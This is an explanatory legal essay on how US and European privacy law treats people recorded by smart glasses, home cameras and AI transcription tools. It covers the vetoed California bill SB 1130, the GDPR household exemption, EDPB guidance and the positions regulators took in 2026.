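In 2026 the California legislature passed SB 1130, a bill by State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes on wearable cameras and microphones, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have made it a crime to use such a device to record someone without their explicit consent in a place of business where the person recorded could reasonably expect privacy. *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* (Austin, 2026) gives changing rooms and doctors' offices as examples of such places.

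From 2028, the bill would also have required wearable recording devices sold in the state to have a light, sound or other signal that a reasonable person nearby would notice. It would have banned disabling the signal and selling technology to do so. People who recorded illegally or disabled a signal would have faced up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $1,500, according to *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026). Companies that knowingly broke the sales rules could have faced civil penalties of up to $2,500. The bill would have exempted some uses of assistive technology by people with disabilities.

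Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. He agreed that reports of invasive uses "demand a legislative response", but considered the bill's definition of a wearable recording device too broad. The definition covered some smartwatches and other everyday devices, which he expected to cause "significant confusion and unintended consequences". He also argued that California already bans recording people without consent in private places and recording confidential conversations. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, had opposed the bill on similar grounds.

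Reyes said the bill would have helped the state respond to the technology's rapid growth. Her office did not answer Sataua's questions about whether she would introduce it again. Newsom's office would not say whether he would support a narrower version.

Newsom's argument about existing law is fairly convincing when applied to the ban on recording. It is weaker when applied to the signal requirement, because the laws he cited punish recording but do not require devices to warn anyone. The right to sue the owner of the glasses is of little use to a woman in a changing room who never notices them. A narrower bill could have kept the signal requirement and listed the devices that needed it.

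The bill would have done little to protect many bystanders. A man filming a woman in the open part of a shopping centre would probably not have broken the recording ban, although she might have noticed a better signal that he was recording. The woman's partner would have gained no protection, because a bedroom is not a place of business and a laptop is not wearable.

Louisiana enacted a different kind of law in 2026. It requires people wearing smart glasses to tell anyone they are talking to directly when they record or transcribe, with some exceptions, according to Sataua. A version the House had passed by April covered private conversations recorded in person with a portable device, and let people sue for damages and legal costs. According to LexisNexis' *Privacy Concerns about Smart Glasses Catch Legislators’ Eyes* (2026), that version did not apply to people recording conversations in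 their own homes. Such an exception leaves out guests, nannies and live-in partners, who are among the people most likely to need notice.

In October 2026 a Pennsylvania House committee advanced a bill that would require visible recording signals. It would also ban devices from using biometric data to identify people other than their users. This ban goes beyond SB 1130 and would apply to a wearer trying to learn a stranger's name. LexisNexis counted at least ten states that had considered bills mentioning smart glasses by April. Most of these bills concerned schools, including one that Utah enacted.

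### Bystanders who never find out

These laws do little for a bystander who never learns that he was recorded, because he won't know to sue, complain to the police or ask for a copy of the transcript. When police tap a phone under a court order, a judge must normally notify the people named in the order afterwards. The Wiretap Act does not require a private person or company to give similar notice to the people they record.

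The federal deadline for suing is two years from when the person first has a reasonable opportunity to discover the violation, so the partner would not lose his claim merely because the transcript had stayed hidden for more than two years. But he would still need evidence, which would be in the woman's account, the facilitator's files or the company's servers.

A plaintiff needs more than a suspicion that an AI system has captured their communications. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed Thele v. Google, in which the plaintiffs alleged that Google had switched on its Gemini AI by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. As Wen explains, they had described what Gemini could read but not what it had read, so they had shown no concrete harm. The Otter.ai plaintiffs, by contrast, alleged actual recordings. The judge in Thele also found that the plaintiffs could not ask for a court order against future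 use, because they could turn the feature off. They have since amended their complaint. The partner cannot turn off the woman's transcription tool, so the second finding would not count against him, but he would still have to show that the tool had recorded him.

California residents can ask large companies what personal information the companies hold about them, even if they are not customers. But bystanders would first have to guess which company to ask, and a company that has stored their words under someone else's account may be unable to match the words to them. No general federal law gives people this right, so most other Americans depend on their own states' laws.

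A class action can help people who do not know that they belong to the class. If the bystanders win or settle their lawsuit against Meta, the company might have to change its practices or delete footage of people who never heard of the case. But somebody has to discover the recordings before anyone can sue. Meta's recordings became known because workers in Nairobi who reviewed them talked to journalists, and a support group's transcripts may have no such reviewers.

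## Data-protection law and recordings made at home

In American wiretap cases, courts mostly look at whether someone in the conversation agreed to the recording. European data-protection law also covers how the recording is later stored, transcribed, shared and used to train AI. The main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the United Kingdom kept in nearly identical form after leaving the European Union. It applies to information about any identifiable living person, and a voice can be enough to identify someone.

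A court or regulator first identifies the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The controller needs a legal basis for each purpose and must tell people what it does with their data. Consent is one possible basis, and "legitimate interests" is another. Doughty Street Chambers' *Through the looking glass*, an overview by British barristers, explains that legitimate interests requires a proper purpose, a real need for the data, and a fair balance with the interests of the person recorded. Recording the woman's partner without his consent can therefore be lawful, but her consent is not enough to make it so.

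### How a camera on a family home lost the household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to what individuals do in the course of a "purely personal or household activity". This household exemption lets people keep address books and film birthday parties without becoming controllers.

The leading case on its limits began after vandals repeatedly broke the windows of František Ryneš's family home. He put up a camera that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. In October 2007 someone shot at a window with a catapult, and the footage helped identify two suspects. One of them complained about the recording, and the Czech data-protection office fined Ryneš.

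The case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which read the exemption narrowly. According to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-212/13 František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), a camera that covers a public space points outwards from its owner's private setting, so filming with it is not a purely household activity. Covering a public space "even partially" is enough, according to the judgment as quoted by Courthouse News.

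The camera could still be legal without the exemption. The Czech court could take into account Ryneš's legitimate interest in protecting his family and home. He also would not have had to inform the people he filmed if doing so was impossible or took disproportionate effort.

Woods (2014) noted in *Bringing data protection home* that the Ryneš ruling might apply beyond fixed cameras, a question that camera glasses now raise. But the ruling does little to protect people recorded inside a house. A smart speaker in a kitchen covers no public space, so a guest it records may have no claim against the host under the GDPR. A nanny has a stronger argument, because monitoring an employee is arguably more than a household activity, though Ryneš did not settle that.

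### Why sound mattered in Fairhurst v Woodard

*Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), heard in the County Court at Oxford, concerned two neighbours in Thame, England. Jon Woodard, an audio-visual technician, had installed several security cameras that recorded video and sound. Mary Fairhurst sued him, saying the surveillance had driven her from her home. Nobody disputed that he was the controller of the recordings. Judge Melissa Clarke assessed the video and sound separately.

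| Device | Pictures | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Doorbell | Justified, because it filmed Fairhurst only as she walked past | Unlawful |
| Driveway camera | Unlawful, because it watched her gate, garden and parking spaces | Unlawful |
| Shed camera | In breach, because Woodard misled her about how much it filmed | Unlawful |

Woodard's use of the driveway camera was unlawful because it filmed none of his own property, and a camera aimed closely at his cars would have protected them with less intrusion.

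Clarke found the sound recordings unlawful largely because the microphones reached so far. A witness had tested similar devices at his own house by walking away from them while counting aloud to ten. The doorbell reliably picked up his voice from up to about 68 feet (21 metres), although on its lowest setting it reliably detected movement only within 17 feet. Clarke acknowledged criticisms of the test but found that the devices captured sound from well beyond the range of their video. People could be recorded without knowing a device was there, and Woodard could probably recognise many of his neighbours by voice alone.

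Clarke considered recording so much sound unnecessary for preventing crime, since most public security cameras work without it. When the dispute began, owners of these devices could not switch the sound off. The manufacturer, Ring, added that option in 2020, but Clarke still held Woodard responsible. A householder can therefore break the law by using a device as its maker designed it.

The case is a limited guide to other disputes. Woodard had lied about his cameras, which counted against him on transparency and helped Fairhurst win a separate harassment claim. A county court's ruling also does not bind other courts, as The Gazette noted. Still, Clarke's reasoning about sound applies well to a laptop microphone, which also picks up people the camera does not show.

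### Who is responsible for the recording in the bedroom

The household exemption covers only individuals, so a charity that transcribes its support group's meetings cannot rely on it, even when the microphone is in someone's bedroom.

| Who | Covered by the household exemption? | Role under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The woman, when she joins the session | Probably | None |
| The woman, if she runs her own note-taker and keeps the transcript to herself | Probably | None, unless she publishes it or uses it for work |
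| The organisation that runs the group | No | Controller |
| The tool's maker, when it only transcribes for the organisation | No | Processor, which follows the controller's instructions |
| The tool's maker, when it uses transcripts to improve its models | No | Controller of that use |

The last two rows follow the reasoning in *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. In one of the guidelines' examples, a bank offers its customers an app that works through a voice assistant. The bank is the controller, but the assistant's maker becomes a controller too if it uses the customers' recordings to improve its own speech recognition.

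The organisation would probably have to rely on legitimate interests to process the partner's words. These might justify capturing his remark briefly and then deleting it, but are unlikely to justify keeping it, because the transcript does not need it.

The GDPR protects the other members less. The partner does not process data merely by listening to them through the laptop, so they have no claim against him under the regulation. The organisation must still keep their data secure, and a court could reasonably expect that to include telling participants to wear headphones.

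### Registered, non-registered and accidental users

The EDPB's guidelines concern assistants that wait for a wake word, but they are the most detailed European guidance on the different people a device may record. They distinguish between registered users, who set up the device or an account, non-registered users, who knowingly talk to someone else's device, and accidental users, who make a request without realising it. They treat background voices separately.

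| Person | Example | What the maker should do |
|---|---|---|
| Registered user | The woman who set up the speaker | Inform her at set-up and ask separately about optional uses of her voice |
| Non-registered user | Her partner, when he asks it for the weather | Inform him and use his data only to answer |
| Accidental user | A guest who says something like the wake word | Inform the guest, and delete the recording on discovering the mistake |
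| Background speaker | Her partner, talking while she gives a command | Consider technology that filters him out |

According to the EDPB, a false activation can hardly count as consent, because consent has to be a clear sign of what a person wants. If a reviewer finds that a recording came from a false activation, the company should delete it immediately and not use it for anything. Under Meta's notice for its glasses, by contrast, the company can keep such a recording for 90 days after detecting the mistake.

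The guidelines are less helpful about how to inform people who have no account. Makers should inform them by the time processing starts, but the EDPB concedes that this "could be especially difficult to fulfil in practice". It recommends lights, sounds and spoken messages that show when a device is listening.

The partner in the bedroom is a background speaker who never addresses the transcription tool, even by accident, so the advice on filtering fits him best.

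### Extra conditions for health data and voiceprints

The GDPR prohibits processing data about health unless the controller meets an extra condition, such as having the person's explicit consent. Legitimate interests alone are not enough. Doughty Street Chambers names addiction services and support groups among the places where a recording may reveal such data.

In the transcript of a substance-use group, the remark about beer could be health data about the woman, since it suggests a relapse. Her explicit consent might cover the use of that data. If staff or software inferred that her partner also had a drinking problem, the organisation would hold health data about a man who had not consented. A clinic may be able to rely on a separate condition for providing health care, but a peer-support group usually cannot.

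A system needs explicit consent to recognise someone by their voiceprint. This complicates speaker verification, one of the better ways to keep bystanders out of the transcript. The EDPB notes that to recognise a registered user, a system may compare her voice with those of everyone nearby, and so process the voiceprints of people who don't know about it. It therefore advises makers to store and compare voiceprints only on the local device, and to start the comparison only when the user asks for it.

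A filter that continuously checks who is speaking would conflict with the second part of this advice, but the EDPB also wants makers to consider ways of recording only the user's voice. The filter could compare voices on the woman's laptop and delete the results at once. This precaution, which also reduces the risk under Illinois law, would ease the conflict, but a regulator might still require her partner's consent. A close-fitting headset microphone would pick up less of his voice without needing a voiceprint.

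### What the organisation would have to tell him

The GDPR has one rule for informing people about data collected directly from them and another for data that come from someone else. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied the first rule to ticket inspectors' body cameras in Stockholm, because the cameras collect data directly from the people they film. The same reasoning probably applies to a microphone. If so, the organisation would have to inform the partner when the tool recorded him, unless he already knew.

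The second rule covers what the woman tells the group about him. If the transcript includes her saying that he drinks, the organisation would normally have to inform him within a month. It does not have to if telling him is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, or if it has a legal duty of professional secrecy. A clinic bound by medical confidentiality will usually have good grounds for not telling him.

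The rule for direct collection does not include these exceptions, though national law may add some to protect other people. But informing the partner could endanger the woman, as could asking him to consent to research. The organisation can best avoid this conflict by not recording him, or by agreeing with the woman beforehand what he may be told.

### Regulators' positions on camera glasses in 2026

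Regulators disagree about when people who wear camera glasses lose the household exemption.

| Regulator | When wearers are exempt | What it expects beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| EDPB, October | When they share a photo or video only with family or a friend, but not when they post it publicly | Makers and AI providers must meet their own duties to bystanders |
| Hamburg, September | Not when they film uninvolved people or allow AI training | Meta should improve the design and default settings |
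| New Zealand, August | Generally, unless what they do with the information is "highly offensive" | Wearers should tell people and not rely on the light |

The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) focuses on what wearers do with recordings. This is hard to reconcile fully with the Ryneš ruling, in which the household exemption did not apply because the camera's view included a public footpath. A tourist who films a busy square and sends the video only to her sister seems exempt under the EDPB's example, but might not be if a court applied Ryneš literally. The statement is not binding and leaves room for case-by-case decisions.

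The EDPB is stricter with companies. It says an AI provider that analyses an image to answer a wearer's question can be the controller of the data about everyone in the picture, even when the wearer is exempt. The provider cannot leave it to the wearer to inform those people. This conflicts with camera makers' privacy policies that make owners responsible for doing so. Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign* reports that the EDPB wants the glasses to use bright lights, sounds or spoken signals.

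Hamburg's data-protection commissioner is stricter and sees hardly any legal basis for wearing the glasses every day in public unless Meta changes them (Krempl, 2026, *Smart Glasses and the GDPR*). The commissioner's staff had taken apart a first-generation pair (Rijo, 2026, *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*). They found that the wake phrase worked almost only for the wearer and that false activations were rare. They also found empty database tables in the app with names such as "face_group", which suggests that Meta had prepared for face recognition but was not using it.

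The recording light was a bigger problem because, on the second-generation glasses, it stayed off when a wearer was only talking to the assistant about the surroundings. The commissioner concluded that Meta generally cannot justify training its AI on bystanders' faces or voices, and that wearers are responsible for getting bystanders' permission. The EDPB puts more of the duty to inform on companies, which is more realistic because a wearer can't explain what Meta does with the data.

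The Dutch regulator warned in September that wearers usually may not simply share or publish footage of other people, including those who appear by chance, according to Nieuws.nl's *AP waarschuwt voor filmen met camerabril* (2026). In November it advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for now. Some of its reasons concerned the wearer's safety more than bystanders' privacy. Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) reports that in a simulated resuscitation, one pair of glasses repeatedly told the user that an ambulance was on its way when it was not.

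The New Zealand Privacy Commissioner says that people filmed without consent by someone wearing smart glasses can ask the wearer to stop, but that the filming will "probably not be illegal". The exemption for personal use no longer applies if the wearer collects, uses or shares the information in a highly offensive way. Relevant factors include how sensitive the information is, how vulnerable the person is and whether the wearer hid the filming. Employers are responsible for glasses that their staff use for work.

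New Zealand's test could protect some people at home better than the European exemption does. In Europe, a man who secretly films his wife undressing and keeps the video to himself could argue that this is a household activity, though he may be committing a crime. In New Zealand, he would probably lose the exemption. New Zealand's privacy commissioner, Michael Webster, still agrees that the law should be reviewed.

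### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, a separate law, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a tone of voice, so the robot co-facilitator that scores "Sad" from a transcript probably falls outside that definition.

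If the robot's developers add video and tone of voice, as they hope to, the definition would cover it. The ban would probably not apply to members of an ordinary support group, which is neither a workplace nor a school, but scoring the facilitator's emotions could break it because the facilitator is at work. Where the ban does not apply, such a tool would count as high-risk once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply. The organisation would also have to inform everyone whose emotions the tool analyses, which could include the partner. The EDPB's guidelines on voice assistants are broader in one respect, as they advise makers not to analyse voices for signs of mental state or illness at all.

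### Why bystanders can rarely use their rights

Under the GDPR, anyone can ask a controller for a copy of the data it holds about them and, in many cases, ask it to delete that data. The EDPB expects makers of voice assistants to offer these rights to people without accounts too. But the partner would face the same two obstacles as under California's law: he would have to know whom to ask, and the organisation would have to find his words in its files.

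An organisation would need a sample of a bystander's voice to search its recordings for him, so he would have to hand over more data to learn what it already had. If the organisation can show that it cannot identify him, the GDPR lets it decline his access request until he provides more information.

He could instead give the woman's name and the date of the session. But the right to a copy must not harm other people's rights, so the organisation could withhold anything that would confirm she attends the group. It should take particular care if it suspects abuse, since a controlling partner could use an access request to find out what she said about him.

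The EDPB suggests letting people access or delete their data by voice command, but warns that anyone nearby could erase someone else's data if the device does not check who is speaking. Checking would usually require a voiceprint, so a household would have to choose between weak protection for its members and more measurement of its guests' voices.

People filmed in public have similar difficulties. Soares cites a study by the German organisation HateAid in which 61% of adults did not recognise the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal. Even people who find out about a recording have trouble proving that a company used their image for AI training.

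The European Commission proposed an unconditional right to object to such training, but the version EU member states agreed on in October 2026 would let companies continue in some circumstances despite an objection. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, believes this would leave people with less control over their data. Neither version would do much to help bystanders who never learn they were recorded.

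Regulators can investigate without a bystander's complaint, as Hamburg's data-protection regulator did, but they cannot see everything either. The Hamburg investigators could not read the glasses' memory chip or most of the encrypted traffic to Meta. They learned more by requesting their own data through a Meta account, which a bystander does not have.

A collective lawsuit could help bystanders, as in the American case against Meta. On 26 November 2026, Dutch groups including the consumer organisation Consumentenbond asked an Amsterdam court to stop sales of Meta's AI glasses and to bar the company from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares reports that the court is expected to rule by 24 December.
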